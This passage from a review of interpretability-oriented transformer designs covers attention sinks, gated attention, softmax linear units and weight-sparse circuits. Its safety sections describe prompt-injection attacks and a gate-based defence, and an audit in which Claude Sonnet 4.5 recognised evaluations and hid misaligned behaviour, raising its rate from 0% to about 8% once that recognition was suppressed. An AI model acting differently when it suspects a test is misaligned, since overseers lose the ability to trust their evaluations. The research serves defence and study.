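Xiaomi adopted the same term in MiMo-V2-Flash, a model in which many layers can attend only to nearby tokens. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) states that the term greatly improved such models, which then matched or surpassed models whose layers could all attend to the whole text. However, the term may not fully replace sink tokens, because it absorbs attention weight without adding anything to the head's output, while an ordinary sink token can also add a roughly constant amount. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) therefore hypothesises that gpt-oss still relies on very large activations at the first token.

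The Qwen team at Alibaba, with academic collaborators, studied gates that multiply a head's output by a number between 0 and 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared 30 variants in models with up to 15 billion parameters. In the most effective one, Y is the attention output, X is the layer's input and W is a matrix of learned weights:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

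A head can now attend to any token and have its output reduced almost to zero. The results below come from 15-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens.

| Gate | Attention on first token | Average of each layer's largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Shared between heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
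| Separate, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The separate gates also raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. The extra parameters do not explain the improvement, because perplexity fell only to 5.953 when Qiu and colleagues instead added query heads with as many parameters as the gate.

But the table also suggests that removing the sink contributed little to the fall in perplexity. The shared gate left 30.1% of attention on the first token and still achieved 85% of the best gate's improvement. Even the gate that could not fall below 0.5, which hardly changed the sink, achieved nearly half of that improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the non-linear step that the gate adds between two linear ones.

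The gate had larger effects on stability and on long texts. At a high learning rate, training failed for an ungated 48-layer model but went normally for a gated one. On RULER, a test of long-context abilities, the ungated model scored 79.5 and the gated one 79.8 at 32,000 tokens, the longest length used in training. After the researchers extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the ungated model scored 31.7 and the gated one 58.8. The researchers suggest that the ungated model's sinks adapt badly to the extension, but acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation.

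Others have since reproduced the basic effect in different settings. In a model with the same architecture as Pythia-410M, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that gating kept the sink small throughout training. *LT2* (2026) reports small but consistent gains from gating in transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, where the sink otherwise grows with each pass. The effect in the largest current systems is less clear. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that neither the architecture nor the text length in the Qwen experiments matches what companies now deploy.

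The learned sink term is the better example of a finding that guided a design, because it directly addresses the requirement that attention weights add to 1. Qiu and colleagues set out to compare gates and turned to sinks largely to explain their results, though they cite earlier work by Bondarenko and others, who gave heads in smaller models a way to do nothing so that the models would be easier to store at low numerical precision.

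### Effects on safety

The smeared-key, H3 and gated-attention experiments measured how well models predicted text, how they scored on ability tests, and how stable or fast they were, but not how safe they were. A gain on these measures does not imply a safer model. Olsson and colleagues note that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate how a model will behave after a long input, so an architecture that improves in-context learning could make some risks harder to assess.

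Two studies from 2026 used related findings about attention and did measure safety. Both modified existing models. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, considered a company that fine-tunes a model on a customer's data, some of which is harmful. For each head, they measured the average attention paid to the sink token, first on harmful answers and then on refusals. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever the first number was higher:

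penalty = λ × average over heads of max(0, sink attention on harmful answers − sink attention on refusals)

The experiment used Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 27.6% of unseen malicious requests. The penalty reduced this to 8.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best competing defence. With the penalty, accuracy on mathematics was 68.5%, compared with 64.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

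The evidence that sinks explain this improvement is weaker. Liu and colleagues contradict themselves about whether disabling the heads with higher sink attention on harmful answers makes the model more or less harmful. Their main experiments also lack a control that applies the same penalty to another attention pattern, so any penalty that trains the model to process harmful answers and refusals differently might produce the same benefit. It is unclear whether the method would work on a gated model, which has almost no sink to adjust.

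In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) used gates to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or email. They built on evidence that some heads copy text and others follow instructions, and gave each head learned gates for trusted and untrusted text. If a head would otherwise divide its attention equally between a user's request and an injected instruction, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the split to about 91% and 9%. For Llama 3.3 70B, training adjusted only 46,080 numbers and left the original weights unchanged.

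The researchers then trained another model to write injections that defeat the defences. Its best attacks succeeded 97% of the time against undefended gpt-oss-20b, 85% against a version fine-tuned on the same safety data, and 10% against the gated version. For Llama, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. Attackers with full access to gpt-oss-20b's weights needed about three times as much computing power to succeed half the time against the gated version.

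*Heads of Security* also includes a control in which every head reduced its attention to untrusted text by the same amount. On AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents, 1.1% of attacks succeeded with the learned gates, and the model completed 59.6% of its tasks. With uniform suppression strong enough to limit successful attacks to 1.5%, it completed only 50.8%. This supports the idea that heads need different treatment, although shuffling the learned gates between heads would be a stricter test.

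The gates reduced performance on some tasks more than others. Scores on standard knowledge tests barely changed, but on another set of agent tasks with no attack, Llama's completion rate fell from 33.7% to 18.3%. In a test where gpt-oss-20b was supposed to warn users about injected instructions in emails, Shilov and colleagues found that the gates reduced its detection rate from 11.0% to 3.1%. Some heads had learned to attend more to untrusted text, and when they left only those heads' gates switched on, detection rose to 28.2%.

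## Softmax linear units and the return of mixed neurons

Each transformer layer has two parts, attention and the MLP. The neurons are in the MLP, and many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to reduce this mixing by changing one function inside the MLP. People then found more of the neurons understandable, and the models performed about as well as before. But the researchers also found signs that the change had hidden some of the mixed features without separating them.

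### An activation function that makes neurons compete

Many transformers apply a function called GeLU to each neuron's input. GeLU is approximately u × σ(1.7u), where u is the neuron's input and σ(1.7u) lies between 0 and 1. Each neuron's output depends only on its own input, so a layer can spread a feature over many neurons without penalty.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced σ with softmax, which attention heads also use. They called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

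SoLU(u) = u ⊙ softmax(u)

Here u is the list of inputs to the neurons in the layer. Because the softmax weights add up to 1, a large input to one neuron reduces the outputs of the others. For example, the inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. The researchers hoped this would encourage the model to give each feature its own neuron.

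In early experiments, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret but reduced performance to that of ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Superposition would explain this loss, since a layer with more useful features than neurons must drop some features if they can't share neurons.

Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding an extra layer normalisation (a rescaling step) after SoLU. They trained models ranging from one layer and about 10 million parameters to 64 layers and about 50 billion. With the extra step, each performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with little difference on most other tests. Training was less than 1% slower.

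### How people rated the neurons

Establishing what a single neuron does takes a lot of work, so the researchers settled for quick judgements. For each neuron, one of them spent one or two minutes looking for a common theme in about 20 passages on which the neuron was highly active. They counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or phrases about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The raters did not know which model a neuron came from.

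"Softmax Linear Units" evaluated the interpretability of 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes. Across the four sizes from 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons were rated interpretable. With 240 neurons of each kind, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 16 to 34 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

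In the 64-layer models, the shares were 33% and 42%. That is a difference of about five neurons in 60, with an interval of about −9 to 26 points, so SoLU may not have helped at this size. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which are harder to recognise in two minutes, but they did not test this.

The researchers also rated 60 neurons from a control, a 16-layer model with the extra layer normalisation but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the ordinary model's and the SoLU model's. The extra normalisation alone may therefore account for some of the improvement, though 60 neurons are too few to tell how much.

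The researchers also found SoLU models easier to explore. In a one-layer model, they identified a neuron that was active on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. They could check this interpretation because neurons in such a model affect the output almost directly. As expected, the neuron made mixed-case fragments more likely and common English words less likely. In larger models, they found separate early-layer neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. They had previously made almost no progress in understanding early MLP layers.

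### How layer normalisation restored the mixed features

Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a list of numbers so that its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. In its plain form, without the learned adjustments that usually follow, it is:

LN(z) = (z − mean of z) / (standard deviation of z)

The researchers originally added layer normalisation after SoLU because they thought it might correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. But dividing by the standard deviation also removes any information about the activations' overall scale. If SoLU shrinks every activation in a list to a tenth of its value, layer normalisation makes them all ten times larger again.

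The table below shows three inputs passing through a layer with four neurons. For the first input, softmax gives the first neuron a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + 3e¹), or about 0.87, and 4 × 0.87 is 3.48.

| Step | Strong response in one neuron | Weak, less concentrated response | Feature shared by two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU | (3.48, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | (0.35, 0.11, 0.11, 0.11) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
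| After layer normalisation | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the first neuron's output is about ten times larger for the strong response than for the weak one. A researcher reading the activations at this point would see one clear response and another that looks negligible. After normalisation the two lists are identical, so later layers receive the same input in both cases.

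The exact match depends on the choice of numbers, because any list with one larger entry and three equal ones normalises to the same values. The shared feature in the last column illustrates superposition better. SoLU reduces it to 0.37 in each neuron, but normalisation brings it back to the same overall strength as the others, because all three normalised lists have a length of 2 as vectors.

The same thing happens in a layer of any size. Softmax divides every entry by the same sum, and layer normalisation cancels any positive factor that all the entries share:

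LN(SoLU(u)) = LN(u ⊙ exp(u) / Σ_m exp(u_m)) = LN(u ⊙ exp(u))

The sum makes the neurons compete within SoLU. It changes the activations that the raters examined, which were taken before the normalisation, but does not affect the model's output. The exponential remains and still amplifies large inputs more than small ones. Elhage and colleagues think this could still push some features into single neurons while others stay in superposition.

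On this account, a SoLU layer contains two groups of features. Those that match single neurons produce large activations and dominate whenever they are present. The rest are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no feature from the first group is active, because normalisation then amplifies them.

To test this, one of the researchers took a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. Using activations from before and after normalisation, he sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that interpretation. Unrelated examples were much more common after normalisation, particularly where the neuron was only weakly active. The theory predicts this, but it was an informal check of one neuron, and he knew which examples came from before normalisation and which from after.

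The raters could not have seen the problem, because they looked only at each neuron's strongest activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a follow-up study, found a similar pattern in very small networks, where many neurons had one "primary" feature with a large weight and several "secondary" features with smaller weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from the primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mix of features. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure, especially for experiments that try to make strong activations easier to interpret.

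### Why a local constraint was not enough

SoLU penalised shared features at one point in each layer, but a model could still predict text better by representing more features. Training could therefore keep the shared features as weak activations that normalisation then amplified. Barez and colleagues conclude that local constraints may not remove a network's incentive for superposition. This is one reason to constrain the whole network, for example by setting most of its weights to zero.

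The performance results fit this explanation. Models lost performance when SoLU suppressed shared features and regained it when normalisation let them through. Elhage and colleagues regard this as circumstantial evidence for superposition. But normalisation may also have helped by making the models easier to train, which was the original reason for adding it.

Hidden features are a particular problem for safety because someone auditing a SoLU model could find a clear meaning for most of its neurons and wrongly believe they had accounted for everything the layer represents. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this danger, and suspected that the remaining features were harder to study than those in an ordinary model. They still considered SoLU an improvement because it let them understand many more features than before. They did not test whether it made models behave more safely.

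### What became of the approach

In September 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* still listed changing the activation function as a promising way to control superposition. In the paper's small networks, a penalty on the total size of the activations easily removed superposition but raised the loss. The paper warned that this increase could be large in language models, which must represent many rarely needed features, such as facts about obscure people.

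A year later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) rejected architectural changes as a way to make every neuron in a language model respond to a single feature. The team had even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons could still respond to more than one feature.

Their explanation uses a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The training text contains four features, A, B, C and D. They are equally common, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess between three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training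 favours the second option, so the neuron becomes polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders, which leave the language model unchanged. Their reconstruction error does not favour mixed features in the same way as next-token prediction loss. In their main example, Bricken and colleagues separated the activations of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into 4,096 features, which were easier to interpret than the neurons.

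SoLU remained in use mainly as a research tool. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested an automated method for describing neurons on a six-layer SoLU model because the model's neurons were easier to interpret. SoLU models remain uncommon, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a limitation of interpretability methods that work only on them.

More recent work has returned to changing the activation function, but with a stricter rule. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. For each token, the model kept the eight largest of the 8,192 neuron activations in each MLP layer and set the rest to zero. SoLU only made weak activations small, so normalisation could amplify them, but rescaling cannot recover an activation that is exactly zero.

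To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each of 100 neurons based on the text that activated the neuron most strongly. The language model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on each of 20 new examples, half of which did not activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
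| Ordinary, with the same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The wider ordinary model scored only slightly higher than the narrower one, so most of the improvement came from sparsity. The test is also better than the one for SoLU because it includes examples on which the neuron should be inactive. But it samples active examples in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron, so it could still miss unrelated meanings that activate the neuron only weakly.

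The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary model's loss. To see what happens with fewer neurons, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical neuron in this MLP combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. One neuron mixed body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns.

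This suggests that polysemantic neurons can result from fitting many features into too few neurons. The sparse model had many more neurons to divide the features among, which may explain why it did better than expected from the argument about one-neuron models. It is unclear whether this would work in a large language model, because the experiment used only simple stories, and the researchers note that a model this small cannot represent features for abstract reasoning or broad world knowledge.

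## Transformers trained with most weights set to zero

Softmax linear units discouraged features from sharing neurons at only one point in each layer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI later constrained the whole network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many neurons, and researchers can trace a computation more easily.

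### Keeping only the largest weights

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues call these entries residual channels. With 1,000 channels, a single neuron has 2,000 connections, any of which could matter.

The OpenAI models have almost the same architecture as GPT-2 and learn from Python code. The main difference is in the training procedure:

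1. At each step, the researchers compute gradients and update every weight in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, they then keep a fixed number of entries, those furthest from zero, and set the rest to zero.
3. Over the course of training, they gradually lower that number from all the entries to the target.

If a matrix contains the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1, and only two can be nonzero, the two with the largest absolute values, 0.9 and −0.7, remain and the rest are set to zero. The researchers still compute gradients for the zeroed weights, so a large enough update will bring one back.

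The limit also applies to biases and token embeddings. The researchers restricted activations too, keeping only about a quarter of them nonzero at each point where parts of the network read or write. Since the limit fixes the number of nonzero weights, they could make a model wider without adding nonzero weights.

### Isolating the circuit for a task

Even a very sparse model has many parts that play no role in a given task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it must close a string with a single or double quote to match the opening quote. In another, it must track whether a variable is a set or a string, because the code continues with ".add" for a set and "+=" for a string.

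They then pruned the model separately for each task by removing nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single entry of an attention head's query, key or value, or a single point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each node has a learned number τ. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text, which is called mean ablation.

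Pruning adjusts these numbers to lower both the task loss and the number of remaining nodes. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so the researchers substituted the gradient of a smooth curve. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. They measured the size of the resulting circuit by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

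### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for matching quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes it in four steps:

1. The embedding of an opening single quote writes to one residual channel, and that of a double quote writes to another.
2. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive for both kinds of quote and so detects that a string has opened. A second neuron is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
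3. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and ignores the tokens in between.
4. The head copies the quote type to the last token, which raises the probability of the matching quote.

To illustrate the last two steps with invented numbers, suppose the text has five tokens, the key is 1 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere, and the query is 5. Without the usual scaling, the opening quote receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%, of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double opening quote, −1 for a single one, and 0 at all other tokens, the head outputs about 0.97 or −0.97, and the sign determines which quote the model predicts.

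The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think that with so few connections, it might be possible to understand the circuit without choosing a task first. But when they looked at the whole training text, only some of the nodes had exactly the same meaning as on the task.

The researchers could test their explanation of a second circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text, so it computes the average of an "open bracket" signal. Another head compares this average with a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which is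 less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.

As predicted, the unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar capability. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list also made the sparse model add a second closing bracket. These predictions are stronger evidence than a readable diagram because they concerned new inputs and the unpruned model.

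The bracket circuit is more complicated than the quote circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out another 59 attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 more connections. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day's work on each, and chose them because they looked simple.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

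The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model that had about the same loss on the training text, and pruned both in the same way. On average over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller at any given task loss. These circuits were sufficient for the tasks, since the model could still do them with every other node fixed at its average, and necessary, since ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance.

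Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured circuit size, which was by counting edges. Their algorithm removes whole nodes and cannot remove individual edges. In a dense model, if it keeps 20 channels and 10 neurons that read from them, the circuit has 200 edges, even if only a few matter. In a sparse model, most of those edges already have zero weight. Counting nodes would avoid this problem.

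Among models with the same total number of weights, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. The researchers explain that a larger model has more ways to arrange the same number of connections. If L₀ is the number of nonzero weights and N is the total, specifying which weights are nonzero takes roughly L₀ log N bits, which grows with N.

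Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Better software and fixing the many neurons that stop working during training could reduce this gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that networks with irregularly scattered zeros will never come close to the efficiency of dense ones. They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than today's general-purpose models have.

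In a forum post with the same title as the paper, OpenAI's researchers therefore call it unlikely that anyone will ever use the method directly to pretrain a frontier model. They mainly hope to train one moderately capable model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, that people can understand completely, and to learn from it how other models might work.

The experiments measured how well the models predicted code and how small their circuits were, but they did not measure safety outcomes, such as the rate of harmful answers or whether an auditor could find a planted goal. The paper mentions deception and refusal only as subjects for future work.

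### Bridges to an existing dense model

One way to avoid this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense model and connected the two with "bridges" before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which converts them back.

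Training the sparse model and the bridges uses three kinds of loss. The first is the usual loss for predicting the training text. The second penalises inaccurate conversions by the bridges. The third applies to hybrid runs, which begin in one model and cross a bridge to the other. It penalises any difference between the predictions from these runs and the dense model's. Without this third loss, the two models could make similar predictions through different computations.

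A researcher can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and apply the corresponding change to the dense one:

change in dense activations = D × (change in sparse activations)

In a test with four-layer models, the researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon made a colon more likely after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

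These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, and that a linear map can translate between those representations. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and two successful edits do not show that the dense model uses the same circuit as the sparse model for each task. For a frontier model, they propose training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow range of texts that matter for safety. This might be affordable, but they have not tried it.

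Developers can also make attention sparse, which Barez and colleagues list alongside weight-sparse training as a way to build interpretability into a model. Sparse attention limits the connections between positions in the text, so researchers have fewer routes to follow when tracing a prediction back to its source. Developers can apply this limit by fine-tuning an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. But sparse attention does not by itself separate the features mixed together in the MLP neurons.

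### Pruned circuits that misdescribe the model

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated the main result with models trained on simple stories. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or question mark. The researcher measured circuit size by counting nodes. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks, so the OpenAI result does not depend entirely on counting edges. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin.

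The same experiments gave reasons to doubt that the circuits matched what the models computed. In one, the researcher invented a nonsense version of the first task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model had learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for the real task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. Pruning can apparently build a mechanism from a model's existing parts, as well as find one the model already uses.

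Some parts also worked differently after pruning. An attention head that helped to choose "he" or "she" attended strongly to the name in the original model but equally to every token in the pruned one. It still moved the right information, because the remaining value channels were active on names and almost inactive elsewhere, but the circuit no longer included the step that finds the name. In another circuit, a node was positive for male names in the original model and negative for female names in the pruned one.

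The clearest failure was on new sentences. In the task with two names, the correct pronoun refers to the first person, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The researcher pruned the model using only sentences where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could pick the correct pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's.

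When both people have the same gender, the second rule always gives the wrong answer. The original model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it could not have relied on that rule. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those runs produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on the new same-gender sentences, so the explanation a researcher obtained could depend on the random seed.

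Layer normalisation may be partly responsible, as it was with softmax linear units. If many nodes each contribute a little to the right answer and pruning keeps only a few, their combined signal is weak, but the final normalisation amplifies it. When the researcher prevented this by fixing the normalisation scale at its value in the original model, the circuits became much larger. This change improved performance on the new sentences in a larger model but worsened it in a smaller one.

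One important difference from OpenAI's work is that the replication set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average value, because this gave smaller circuits. Its author later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The failures show that a small circuit with a low task loss is not enough evidence that the circuit is faithful to the model. Because of this difference, they do not prove that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong, and the bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes by the unpruned model.

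Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is an imperfect test. They wanted some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Another researcher responded to the replication by reporting similar problems when pruning other large networks of components, where pruning can remove parts whose effects cancel out. That researcher suggested removing different parts at random, or choosing them to make the circuit fail, because a faithful circuit should keep working in either case.

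### Explaining weights one at a time

Pruning starts from a task, so it cannot show what a weight does outside that task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) chose individual weights from the MLP layers and studied when each one matters across the kind of text the model was trained on. They used OpenAI's sparse model, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and the small dense model Pythia-70M.

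The researchers set one weight at a time to zero and found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most. For each weight, a language model examined these places and wrote up to 100 short Python conditions that might describe them, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". The researchers tested each condition by restoring the weight only where the condition held, and again only where it did not.

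Let L₀ now stand for the loss of the intact model, L_off for the loss with the weight removed everywhere, L_in for the loss with it restored where the condition holds, and L_out for the loss with it restored everywhere else. The scores are:

Recovery = 1 − (L_in − L₀)/(L_off − L₀)

Inverse = 1 − (L_out − L₀)/(L_off − L₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring it where the condition holds lowers the loss to 2.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0009, the inverse is 0.1. The researchers accepted a condition if recovery was at least 0.75, the inverse was at most 0.25, and the condition held at no more than half of the positions. The last rule excludes descriptions so broad that they would fit almost any weight.

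They scored each condition on the text used to write it, on new text, and on ten further samples. In the strictest test, a weight counted only if its average score on the ten samples was reliably high.

| Model | Original text | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
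| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the sampled nonzero weights. The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. A single weight usually has a smaller effect in a dense model, which makes its role harder to measure. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ranking among weights with effects of similar size. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test.

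Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable explanation. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the explained share, 12 to 31%. Using a different language model to write the conditions changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. The true share could be higher than the table shows, because a short Python condition cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person".

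An explanation of this kind also covers less than a circuit does, because it shows when a weight matters but not what the weight contributes. It can still correct an overly simple account of a neuron. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model seemed to detect numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights responded to different cases, including numbers with one, two or three digits.

The researchers suggest that developers could use the share of explainable weights to compare architectures, or train models to increase it. In either case, developers would need to check that the explanations remain accurate, since training to increase this share could favour weights that are easy to describe without making the whole model easier to understand. The researchers did not test whether having more explainable weights makes a model safer.

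### Complete understanding or tools that help now

Work on sparse models reflects one view of what interpretability research should try to achieve. In his December 2025 personal essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares this understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program directly instead of guessing from printed messages. Such understanding would be particularly useful if a model were scheming, because different explanations might predict the same outward behaviour.

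Gao's other main argument is that a developer who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of anticipating when it will fail on future systems, which will probably differ greatly from current ones. He also thinks progress is measurable. A well-known circuit from 2022 involved more than two dozen whole attention heads, while his team can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six attention channels and neurons. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because his team trained new models to be interpretable, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

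He concedes that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Every current technique still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He proposes improving the tests and the methods together until there is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, then using what people learn from it to build one at the level of GPT-2.

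A few days earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced the opposite choice in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would help make advanced AI safer. It wanted to test each method on a concrete task and to try the simplest methods first. Its work on sparse autoencoders had influenced this decision. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the autoencoders on measures such as reconstruction error, but felt it learned far more once it tried them on practical tasks, where they often did no better than simpler methods.

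Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders gave no better result. The researchers did not need a complete account of the model to discover that the original test result was misleading.

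Nanda and colleagues see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough for frontier use, which fits OpenAI's own cost estimate. They still consider complete understanding a reasonable bet, but want to judge it by its results on practical tasks. In a comment on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one reader also objected to Gao's aim in principle. The reader argued that being certain of an explanation requires ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that might change the answer, and that large models probably contain too much detail for that.

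Another reader defended Gao's position by arguing that deeper understanding could help developers avoid teaching a model to evade their detectors, because they might be able to find and correct the cause of a problem. No one has yet used a weight-sparse circuit to correct unsafe behaviour.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long pursued a full account of neural networks, has also moved over the past year towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A full account has proved difficult, while the need for practical tools has grown. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may miss more if they read only what a model writes. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks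 by AI systems on people and computers.

One of the more successful practical tools translates activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, this tool helped auditors find cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly require faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey reports that such tools now support monitoring in production but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

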